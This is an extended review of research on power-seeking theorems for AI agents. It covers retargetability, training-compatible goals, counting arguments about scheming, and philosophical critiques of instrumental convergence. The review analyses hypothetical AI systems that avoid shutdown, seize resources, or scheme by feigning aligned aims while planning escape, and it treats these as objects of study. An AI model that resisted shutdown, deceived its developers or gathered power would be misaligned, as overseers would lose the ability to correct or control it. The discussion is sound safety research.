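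This agent still maximizes, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider one that has to learn the value of each move. On most trials it repeats the move that looks best so far, and on a fraction ε of trials it explores. They show that the probability it has missed the best move after 100 trials is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. If it explores on a tenth of the trials, this bound is about 8 per cent. Swapping the rewards therefore still changes what it usually learns, and the four-to-one ratio holds. This is an easy case of learning, though, because with five moves and fixed rewards the agent nearly always ends up with the optimal choice.

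Choosing an opening move for its own sake also has nothing to do with power. Suppose the agent dies unless it goes down the ladder, so that four of its five possible moves are fatal. It then dies under most settings if it cares about the move itself, but tends to survive if it cares about where it ends up, because it can reach much more by going down. Whether retargetability favors survival therefore depends on whether the setting assigns value to moves or to outcomes, just as the earlier count depended on whether the agent's goals were about button presses or screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and also less useful for getting a task done.

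They therefore look at outcomes and ask whether the agent leaves the first room. The reward depends only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. Far more screens can appear only if the agent leaves than can appear if it stays, because the screens outside show other rooms, scores and collections of items. If the ratio, rounded down to a whole number, is n, then for an agent that maximizes this reward, at least n times as many arrangements of the rewards favor leaving as favor staying. Nobody counted the screens, but n is plainly large.

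### Satisficers, random choosers and stubborn agents

Turner and Tadepalli prove that a broad class of decision rules is retargetable, including every rule that chooses among options based only on their expected utilities (their average utilities when chance plays a part). If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce those copies leave the whole set of options unchanged, then at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit favor B as favor A.

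When Pac-Man's options have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a satisficer picks at random among those that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent can pick any option, but its chance of picking one grows exponentially with that option's utility.

| Decision rule | Arrangements where survival is more likely | Where death is more likely | Where they are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
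| Pick the best ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the worst ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick an ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The satisficer is a weaker case than it seems. According to a caption in the paper, survival has a strict advantage in two thirds of the arrangements under this rule too, but the paper's figures show a strict advantage in only a third and ties in the rest. The theorem still holds because death never has the advantage, but a satisficer whose two acceptable endings are death and a fruit has no tendency towards either.

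The result nevertheless shows that the tendency to seek power persists when an agent settles for good enough instead of the maximum, or chooses the best of a few plans drawn at random. This undercuts the common hope that such changes would make an agent safe. The tendency also persists when an agent mixes decision rules, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to act as a satisficer or as a Boltzmann-rational agent.

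The agent that always picks death is not retargetable, because no change of utilities changes its choice. But the formal definition does include some procedures that nobody can steer. It requires a rearrangement of the utilities to reverse every choice of death. An agent that always picks the cherry meets this requirement because it never chooses death. Random choice also qualifies, because it ignores the utilities and survives two times out of three under every arrangement.

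Turner and Tadepalli define a trained policy as seeking power when its actions lead to states from which an optimal agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. An agent that chooses outcomes at random can meet this definition without valuing power or anything else. Turner and Tadepalli add in a footnote that choosing a random outcome is different from acting at random, as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, an agent that presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost, but one that picks a random final screen and plays well enough to reach it has to avoid the ghosts on the way.

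The agent does show a form of seeking after the random choice, when it plans how to reach the screen it has picked. This planning takes competence, and it would give the agent a reason to avoid anything that blocked the route. When the choice is a single move, there is no route to plan, so an agent that picks its first move at random avoids *down* four times out of five without trying to.

The setting doesn't have to describe a goal either. In another of the paper's examples, a dial has the numbers 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the dial is at 1 and survives otherwise, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. If an engineer relabeled the dial so that only 6 meant survival, most settings would lead to death, even though the game would be the same.

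### Whether better training makes agents easier to retarget

For a real system, the relevant procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces an agent that then acts. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this process becomes more retargetable as training methods improve, and they use *Montezuma's Revenge* to explain why.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game, so it never picked up even the key in the first room. Because it never receives any of the rewards, changing their weights can't retarget it to leave that room. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword, but prefers to stay and keep the key, then the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights should send it after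 the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still. They inferred all this from published scores and the map of the game, without training any agents.

The swap matters less in this example than the argument suggests. The agent can finish with both the key and the sword, and because the weights are all positive, having both is always worth more than having the key alone. An agent that made the most of what it had explored would therefore leave the room under every choice of weights. This behaviour depends on people rewarding the agent for collecting things, as with resources in StarCraft.

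There is also a large middle ground between DQN and an algorithm that explores everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training finds the sword in three runs out of ten and otherwise leaves the agent in the first room. If all the reward is on the key, the agent stays. If the reward is moved to the sword, the agent leaves in only three runs out of ten, so staying is still more likely and the process is not retargetable out of the room. Apart from the agent that always picks death, the rules in the table above treat all outcomes alike, whereas a learning algorithm discovers some outcomes more easily than others, and swapping the rewards does not change which ones are easier to discover.

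Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge one version of this problem. If every item has a weight of zero, rearranging the weights changes nothing, and a learning algorithm's built-in tendencies (its inductive bias) would keep the agent in the first room, so they exclude this reward function. For less extreme cases, they rely on the algorithm being good enough to overcome its bias.

Their argument about advanced AI combines results of very different strength:

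| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favor B. | Theorem |
| Rules based only on expected utility are retargetable when B contains copies of A. | Theorem |
| An agent that learns its first move by trial and error is four-fold retargetable. | Proof for one simple learner |
| An algorithm that explores enough of the game can be retargeted out of the first room. | Informal argument |
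| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. | Speculation |
| Different rewards give advanced agents different internal goals, and most of these lead them to seek power in the real world. | Speculation |

One reason to accept the fifth step is that people want training methods that work for many tasks. A method that can produce only a room-cleaning robot is less useful than one that can also produce a cooking robot. Turner and Tadepalli also use this step to explain why reinforcement learning had seemed safe up to 2022. On their account, agents failed to resist shutdown because they could not learn such complicated behavior, not because their rewards gave them no reason to resist.

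But the same flexibility helps the designers. A training process that can produce an agent that goes almost anywhere can also produce one that stays where they want it. The theorem implies that most settings lead out of the room, but designers need only one that doesn't, and choosing the right setting has more effect when the process is more retargetable. For the sixth step, Turner and Tadepalli offer an analogy that they themselves label speculation. Changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities.

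They also list cases where the results give no cause for concern. One is an AI whose interests match ours. We would want a robot mapmaker to keep itself running, for example. Another is a procedure that isn't retargetable, and Turner had earlier suggested imitation learning as an example. A system that copies people is biased towards the behavior in its training data and has no utility function to rearrange.

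### What forum readers found

The most technical criticism in the forum discussion of the paper concerned the word "most". A commenter gave a small example with three options and three settings, in which each number measures how strongly a setting favors an option:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second option | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third option | 2 | 3 | 1 |

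The first option beats the second under two of the three settings, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. "Most" settings therefore favor each option over the next, in a circle. Turner's 2021 paper already included a warning that two such comparisons may not combine into a ranking, but a full circle is worse because no option can then count as the one the agent tends to choose.

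The commenter proposed adding up the numbers for each option across the orbit, which can't produce a circle. In this example all three options total 6, so they tie. Turner called the proposal a nice contribution and agreed with the parts he could check in about ten minutes. The commenter later found that the problem doesn't arise when options are compared on a yes-or-no property, such as whether an option is optimal, because the option with more yeses wins the vote. The 2021 results about which actions are optimal are therefore unaffected. The problem can arise only for quantities that come in degrees, including the probabilities that the 2022 paper added.

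Another reader was impressed by the result but found its conclusion weaker and less clean than one would want, because it is unclear what to make of a tendency that exists only across an orbit. This reader also asked how language models would get around the theorems if they turned out to be useful. One participant suggested that a model trained to predict text has no particular goal of its own, and that people can then gradually shape it to reflect the full complexity of what they want. The participant conceded that it would probably still be easy to get such a model to behave badly.

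A commenter also raised the question of which goals people would plausibly specify, noting that people tend to write simple utility functions with a few parameters. The commenter expected the basic argument to hold for most of these functions, but was unsure how far. Turner replied that he had meant to include this in his list of limitations.

### One trained system

Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. A finished system has been trained once, with one reward function. Later, in a discussion of an introductory article on the theorems, a commenter argued that changing the reward function means training a new agent. On this view, the theorems describe a collection of agents, most of which seek power, but don't show that any given agent will probably seek power. The article's author answered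 that the reward function is part of the training procedure, not the agent, and the two then agreed that they disagreed mainly about wording.

The dial with six numbers illustrates the difficulty. If somebody has set the dial without telling us where, and we think all six positions equally likely, the agent has a five-sixths probability of surviving. If we can read the dial, the other five positions don't matter. Developers are closer to the second case because they know which reward function they used. They don't know how the agent will behave as a result, but they can't find that out by counting other reward functions.

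Turner would reply that knowing which setting was chosen is little help to designers who can't work out what behaviour it will produce. He argued in 2021 that the more ways there are for designers to go wrong, the more likely they are to have done so. This is reasonable if their attempts are not much better than guesses. But designers can also train a system, watch what it does and change the reward function, and each round makes the final choice less like a random draw from the orbit.

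The theorem applies more directly to a finished system that takes its goal as an input, such as a planner that receives a utility function or an assistant that follows instructions. Users can retarget such a system without further training, and the theorem covers what it would do across rearrangements of its goal. It still weights every rearrangement equally, including goals that no user would give the system.

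## Whether a count of reward functions predicts what training produces, 2022–2026

Turner and Tadepalli used retargetability to drop the assumption that agents find the best plan, but they still drew conclusions by rearranging and counting reward functions. In a 2022 forum essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that he and many other researchers had misunderstood what a reward function does in training.

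### Reward as a training signal

In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas in reinforcement learning it is part of the training program. The program computes a reward for what the system does and uses it to set how much to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes reward as a tool for controlling the strength of these adjustments.

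Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and a single parameter h sets its probability of turning left at 1/(1 + e^(−h)). At h = 0 the probability is 1/2. When the robot turns left and receives a reward r, an early method called REINFORCE adjusts h as follows:

change in h = learning rate × r × (1 − probability of turning left)

With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 raises h to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Afterwards the robot is more likely to turn left, but it has no record of the reward, and nothing in the formula makes it want more reward. A large network might learn to represent reward and pursue it, but we can't tell from the formula whether it will.

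Suppose developers train Russell's coffee robot by trial and error, and it never tries the button that switches off the human. Training reinforces walking to the coffee, because that is what the robot did before the reward arrived. Pressing the button is still optimal for this reward function, but training has given the robot no tendency to press it, so a theorem about the optimal policy doesn't describe this robot.

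Some systems do pursue reward directly, and Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, is one of them. Readers of his 2024 memo raised the harder case of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One argued that a long enough search corrects the network's mistaken estimates, so the program as a whole maximizes the reward for winning. Turner replied that AlphaZero was still extremely good without the search, so most of its skill didn't come from searching. Another reader thought the confusion came from similar wording, since a policy optimized *for* reward in training may not be *optimal* for reward.

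Turner thought the 2021 paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and that the 2022 paper made it to a lesser degree. He later added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper, and thought they made it "at least passable in this regard".

The count may still be useful despite the correction. If a trained system has a goal, even one that differs from its training reward, researchers can ask how many of the goals it might have learned favor avoiding shutdown.

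### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) of DeepMind count only the goals that training leaves open. They accept that a system may not learn to pursue its training reward. They also accept that training shapes the system's goals, so nobody should treat those goals as a random choice from all possible reward functions.

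They divide the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A goal, which they represent as a reward function, is *training-compatible* if the trained agent's action in every training state is the best one for that goal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

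Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else, and from which it cannot reach any of the training states. They argue that in this case, swapping the rewards of two new states does not change which actions were best in training, so the result is another training-compatible goal.

The rest of the proof compares shutdown with a place the agent can keep returning to, such as a room. Let V be the expected number of visits to the room, with later visits counting for less:

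V = P(in the room at step 1) + γ × P(in the room at step 2) + γ² × P(in the room at step 3) + …

If the agent can enter the room on the next step and stay, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Krakovna and Kramar count shutdown as a single visit, so the agent collects its reward only once. Suppose V is greater than 1 and no reward is negative. Then, leaving aside ties at zero:

- If shutdown is best, r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(room), so r(shutdown) > r(room).
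- After the swap, going to the room earns V × r(shutdown), which is more than the r(room) that shutdown now earns.

The swap therefore turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on. Each room with V greater than 1 gives a different swap. With n such rooms, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. That fraction is three quarters for three rooms and 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

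More rooms qualify as γ approaches 1. A room where the agent can stay counts at γ = 0.5 only if the agent can reach it on the next step, and at γ = 0.9 if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

### What the proof assumes

Counting shutdown as a single visit makes the result much easier to prove than Turner's. In his models, an agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward at every step forever, so a corridor of two squares could make dying the better choice for most rearrangements of the rewards. Here a delay rarely matters, because a surviving agent can collect rewards many times, while one that shuts down collects only once.

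However, the result depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose shutdown and three rooms have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, γ is 0.9, and the agent can enter any room on the next step and stay. Surviving is best in all 24 arrangements. Now subtract 4 from every reward. Shutdown gives a reward of −4 at worst, and only once, while staying in even the best room gives a discounted total of −10 or lower, so shutdown is best in all 24. In Turner's models, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which choice is best. Krakovna and Kramar state that they assume rewards are never negative, but this excludes an agent that gets a negative reward for every further step.

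They list five other assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- the goal is a random draw from the training-compatible goals;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- γ is high;
- the agent can't get back to any training state from the new one.

The proof also seems to need a separation in the other direction, meaning that the agent couldn't have reached the new states from the training states. Suppose the agent could have entered one of the new rooms during training but never did. If a swap gives that room a very high reward, staying away from it was a mistake, and the new goal no longer fits the agent's training behavior. The separation holds between levels in a video game, but it is less plausible for a robot that has worked for months in a building where the off switch was always within reach.

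The result depends mostly on the assumption of a random draw, though the proof needs only the slightly weaker assumption that each swap leaves a goal exactly as likely as before. The result follows if training is as likely to produce a goal that values room 3 as one that values being switched off to the same degree. But Krakovna and Kramar don't derive this assumption from anything about how training works.

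### The mouse and the cheese

Turner criticized the paper in an online discussion with Krakovna. His example was a network he and others had studied that guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five block of squares. Outside that setting, a training-compatible goal can reward anything, and might reward the mouse only for reaching the bottom left square. Very few of these goals would make the mouse look for cheese in new mazes or head for the top right.

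Turner had predicted that the network would tend to do both, because training had reinforced both, and he reported that it did. He thought this behavior would have had almost no chance of occurring if the network's goal were drawn at random from those compatible with its training.

Krakovna agreed that one can't generally predict a system's behavior in new situations this way. Her narrower claim was that we can predict the agent will probably avoid shutdown, even if we don't know where it will go. She also suggested that the motivations Turner described would themselves lead to some power-seeking.

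A mouse in a hypothetical new maze can stop for good on any of 100 squares, one of which switches it off. If its goal is drawn at random, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the off switch. A mouse that has simply learned to go to the top right will usually avoid the switch too, so its survival wouldn't show which account is correct. But if the switch is in the top right corner, a mouse with the learned habit may go straight to it, while one with a random goal would still probably avoid it. Krakovna's prediction can therefore be right most of the time even if the assumption behind it is false, and it is least reliable when shutdown resembles something that training has rewarded.

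They also disagreed about whether trained networks have goals of this kind. Turner doubted that the mouse network contained a reward function that it tried to maximize. He suspected that several simpler tendencies competed for control, and that their influence depended on the mouse's position. Another participant replied that the theorem only requires the agent to *behave* as if it were maximizing some reward function. He compared this to an object's momentum, which doesn't depend on what is written on the object's label. Krakovna accepted this reading and said her argument didn't need an explicit reward function inside the network.

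Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behavior after the fact, but that doing so does not help predict the behavior. Krakovna objected that Turner's talk of "motivations" was too vague to test. Turner conceded that his theory needed more precision, but said his prediction about the mouse had been clear enough to check.

By the end they had narrowed the dispute. In a post from which Krakovna and Kramar took their title, Rohin Shah had written that the idea that an AI system has an objective should be *probable*, meaning there is good reason to expect real systems to have one, and *predictive*, meaning it helps us work out what they will do in new situations. Turner agreed that power-seeking is predictive given the paper's assumptions, but denied that the assumptions are probable. He still expected many agents with goals to seek power, though he didn't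 think the paper provided a valid argument for this.

Krakovna said she had meant the paper for standard reinforcement learning. Turner at first saw nothing in the proof that excluded language models, then accepted that their fine-tuning usually includes a penalty, absent from the paper, for moving too far from the original model.

### 992 sums

In 2024 two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, criticized this style of reasoning more generally in the essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. Turner quoted a draft of it at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

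They disputed an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. Carlsmith had set out the argument in a later report, *Scheming AIs*. On this argument, a system that scores well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now would help it pursue that goal later. There are in this sense "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

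Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a network on sums of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such sums, with 19,999 possible answers. The training data contained 992 of them. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

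19,999^99,999,008

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new sums. If we picked one at random, with equal chances for each, we'd expect it to get about 5,000 of the remaining sums right, or one in 19,999. Belrose and Pope found the share that gets more than half right too small to calculate with standard high-precision software. Yet trained networks do learn to solve new sums.

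The example shows that even if most of the functions that fit the data have a property, that is a poor reason to expect a trained network to have it. Training has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some solutions much more readily than others, and in this case it favors something close to addition.

Training can still find a solution that people don't want. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of going for the coin, and that rule is also simple, fits the data and works in new levels. Belrose and Pope's example gives us a reason to expect regular behavior in new situations, but not necessarily the behavior the developers intended.

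### Counting parameters instead of functions

Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong thing. Evan Hubinger, a well-known proponent of the argument about scheming, agreed that one can't draw valid conclusions by counting functions, but said his own arguments had always concerned the number of parameter settings that produce each kind of behavior, or the Solomonoff prior, a standard theoretical measure of simplicity that gives shorter programs more weight.

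Counting parameter settings can give a very different answer from counting behaviors. Suppose a machine does one thing if all three of its switches are on and another if any of them is off. The second is only one of two behaviors, but seven of the eight switch settings produce it, so setting the switches at random will usually produce it too. Similarly, far more of a network's parameter settings might produce something like addition than any particular list of arbitrary answers.

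Turner accepted part of this. In a footnote, he cited evidence that the volume of parameter settings that produce a function predicts well how likely training is to find it, which makes counting parameter settings "far more appropriate" than counting functions. But he noted that Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to use such counts effectively. One commenter hoped that singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to measuring these volumes, would eventually help. Turner thought the appeal to the Solomonoff prior was even weaker than the appeal to a count of functions, which at least has some connection to neural networks.

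Turner's theorems are even less directly about parameters than the counts Belrose and Pope criticized. The theorems count reward functions, many of which lead to the same behavior. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best plan unchanged. Turning the theorems into a claim about parameters would require showing that swapping the rewards of two states leaves the volume of the corresponding parameter settings about the same. This might be true of two identical rooms on opposite sides of a corridor, if the training data treat left and right alike. There is no obvious reason for it to be true of a room and an off switch, which give the network different inputs and have different roles in the data.

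A count over parameters may predict what training produces better than a count over reward functions does. But nobody has done the parameter count that the argument for power-seeking would require, and the result could either support the argument or undermine it.

### Turner's judgment of his own papers

In a footnote to the memo's discussion of counting, Turner wrote, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," explaining that he had written two papers on them, in 2021 and 2022. Elsewhere in the memo, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had thought reinforcement learning produced reward maximizers. In the 2023 discussion with Krakovna, he had said that he sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers.

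He has also written more warmly about the theorems. In a note on the 2022 paper, he calls them "really cool" and says he still likes the 2021 paper, is proud of it, and thinks it was well written within its scope. In a September 2024 footnote, he says he no longer feels so pessimistic about technical alignment, but he does not retract that statement.

These views are compatible. Turner has not found an error in the main theorems, but he rejects the idea that they show what training will produce. The 2021 paper encouraged that idea by predicting that its conclusions would carry over to learned policies.

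His change of mind also has limits. The 2024 memo is about language models trained on large amounts of text and then given some further training from human ratings. It explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. One reader described a system trained for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions in varied environments, until it could pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that building it could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it. Another commenter doubted that even the leading models of early 2024 had received only light training of this kind.

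One reader asked why Turner had put the power-seeking papers in this category, since the reader thought power-seeking resulted from optimization and involved no counting. That is true of the informal argument. Russell's robot has a reason to disable the human because its goal is to fetch coffee, regardless of how many other goals would give it the same reason. The theorems add a claim about how common such goals are, and Turner's criticism of counting applies to using that claim as a forecast.

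### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad objects to the same inference without relying on facts about neural networks. In his example, an agent in the 2021 paper's maze values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but Thorstad calls these rearrangements "motivationally inert" because the agent acts only on the values it has.

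He then looks for a reading that would make them relevant. Perhaps the agent was lucky, and could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements if its designers had built it a little differently or trained it in a slightly different environment. In that case, we should expect many similar agents to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad illustrates his objection by imagining that he can either help an old lady cross the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Thorstad denies that he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them, compared with one of two before. But the longer list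 of possible crimes doesn't make it much more likely that he would have grown up to commit one.

A defender of the theorems can reply that the example assumes what is in dispute. People learn about robbery from parents, laws and others' reactions, so we shouldn't expect their values to be random. Krakovna and Kramar's result covers situations where training gave no such guidance. Thorstad thinks this gap will shrink as systems learn from more varied data. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors for research and gave sensible moral reasons.

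That answer is evidence that the model can tell what people would find monstrous, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could act on its plans. An agent can know that people disapprove of something and do it anyway. Thorstad's objection still defeats an argument that assumes every rearrangement is equally easy to produce. But it doesn't show how often training will go wrong, which someone would need to know to be reassured.

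### When equal weights are reasonable

The best argument for counting reward functions starts from ignorance about which rewards a system will be trained on. Turner and colleagues describe someone who knows the environment in which a system will operate but not the exact rewards its developers will use, and someone who wants to reason about future systems whose details are still unknown. If such a person has no information that distinguishes one state from another, it would be arbitrary to think the agent more likely to value one than the other. Giving every rearrangement of rewards among the states the same probability is one way to express this ignorance.

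The weights don't have to be equal, either. Suppose there are n swaps of the kind that Krakovna and Kramar use, and training makes each goal that favors shutdown at most k times as likely as any of its rearranged partners. The probability that the agent shuts down is then at most k/(k + n). If there are 1,000 rooms and training makes goals that favor shutdown ten times as likely as their partners, the agent still has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown. Someone who rejects the conclusion must therefore expect training to favor shutdown strongly.

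But training can favor some outcomes strongly enough to overcome a large number of alternatives, when it provides information about the choice. A network trained on 992 sums learned a good function for addition, although the number of alternative functions has more than 430 million digits. It could do this because those sums had something in common with the sums it wasn't trained on.

Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether training provides information about shutdown. If we know that developers have rewarded a system for stopping when told to in thousands of different situations, a new request to stop resembles the old ones, and we have no justification for treating "stopped" as just another state. The system might still resist, perhaps because it learned to stop only while people were watching, but we can't determine how likely that is by counting rearranged goals. If training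 never involved shutdown, we know much less, and the count is a more reasonable starting point. Even then, the result depends on how one divides the world into states, as Thorstad's Dreamland showed. Tarsney's warning about theorems that rest on specific assumptions also applies, because giving all rearrangements equal weight is an assumption about the agent's final goals.

The inference from "most of the goals in this set favor avoiding shutdown" to "a trained system will probably avoid shutdown" fails because it works only for someone who knows almost nothing about the training, and developers know a good deal. Krakovna and Kramar improved the inference by removing goals that training rules out, but they then treated the remaining goals as equally likely. The mouse and the 992 sums are both evidence against that assumption.

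The theorems still hold, and so does a more modest conclusion that doesn't depend on counting reward functions. A system has a reason to avoid shutdown if it plans ahead for some goal, shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal, and it cares about nothing else that would make it accept being switched off. Ngo and colleagues try to address directly whether training produces such systems, arguing that it will reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. Their argument may be wrong, but Belrose and Pope's example doesn't refute it, because the argument doesn't depend on how many goals of each kind there are.

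## From keeping options open to disempowering people, 2023–2026

An agent can avoid shutdown and keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who care enough about the future would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it. Even if training produced exactly the behavior the theorems describe, someone would still have to explain why people would lose control as a result. Three philosophers have examined this step and disagree about how much of it is sound.

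### Three claims about power

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains two claims, and Thorstad adds a third:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: these agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

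Even the first claim needs more support. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim adds a question of degree. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over the human race, partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

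The risk argument needs the third claim. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) judged that the theorems of Turner and his successors establish at most the second, and only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Going further is hard because of how the theorems count reward functions. A reward function that barely favors survival counts once in its orbit, and so does one under which the agent would give up almost anything to survive. A large majority favoring survival therefore doesn't show how much harm the agents would accept.

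Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong step in the argument for AI risk. People who worry about power-seeking first have to argue that AI systems would try to take control. Showing that the systems would resist shutdown helps only later, as a reply to skeptics who say we could simply switch them off. On this reading, shutdown avoidance explains why a system that already wants control might succeed, but not why it would want control.

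A defender can use the theorems differently. Russell's coffee robot disables the human only because the human might switch it off, so its motive for taking control is to avoid shutdown. Thorstad allows that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering all of humanity as necessary for staying on. But disempowering humanity is much harder than disabling one person in a room, and a system might protect itself just as well, with less effort, by hiding a copy of itself or becoming too useful to switch off. The theorems don't compare these strategies, so the defender needs another premise about what staying on requires.

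The formal definition of POWER doesn't supply that premise. POWER is the reward an optimal agent could collect, averaged over the goals it might have. If we know that the agent wants to save the whales, there is only one goal to average over, and the agent has more POWER the better placed it is to save them. If we know that it wants to be shut down, its POWER is highest when it is shut down. Thorstad compares this with three ways people might lose power, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could hold illegitimate power over people, people could lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or they could lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. None of these follows merely from an agent being well placed to achieve its goals.

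Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to the third claim, since their theorems are about seizing resources. But their agent strips a region of resources only when it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, which he does because he cares little for the beans. He adds that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then prefer to bring resources into it. A large weight makes the agent care more about the region, but doesn't ensure that it wants the same things there as the residents do.

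In the same 2024 version, Thorstad complains that these models describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to consider the reasons against it. He accepts that a system might understand such reasons without being moved by them, but thinks anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He first shared a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* and published the final version in 2024. He challenges Bostrom's later suggestion that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

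Gallow calls the agent Sia and supposes that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He has doubts about this assumption because a capable system may have no desires at all, and a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. He grants it anyway to test whether Bostrom's conclusion would follow. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what the agent would pursue, and he tests only the second.

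In his model, a desire function gives every possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia's desires. Random sampling means three things:

- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well on average.
- A world is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

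The worlds also include what Sia chose. Otherwise, the model would rule out the possibility that she dislikes interrupting her calculation of π to use people's atoms for something else.

The first result counts against Bostrom. If Sia's desires are random and she faces a one-off choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

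With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is slightly biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and each of the other two is a coin toss between two outcomes. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme than single values. If all the values come from the same bell curve, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. The certain act is also the most likely to be worst. Gallow proves that, with n acts, Sia chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (a quarter when n is 3), which limits the bias.

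He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't be sure what she will choose afterwards. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival may also make the future less predictable than her death would.

Two further biases appear when one choice leads to another. The first is towards keeping Sia's current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Three worlds could result: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes most, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, though not all. This is the only item on Bostrom's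 list that he recovers, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this one, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

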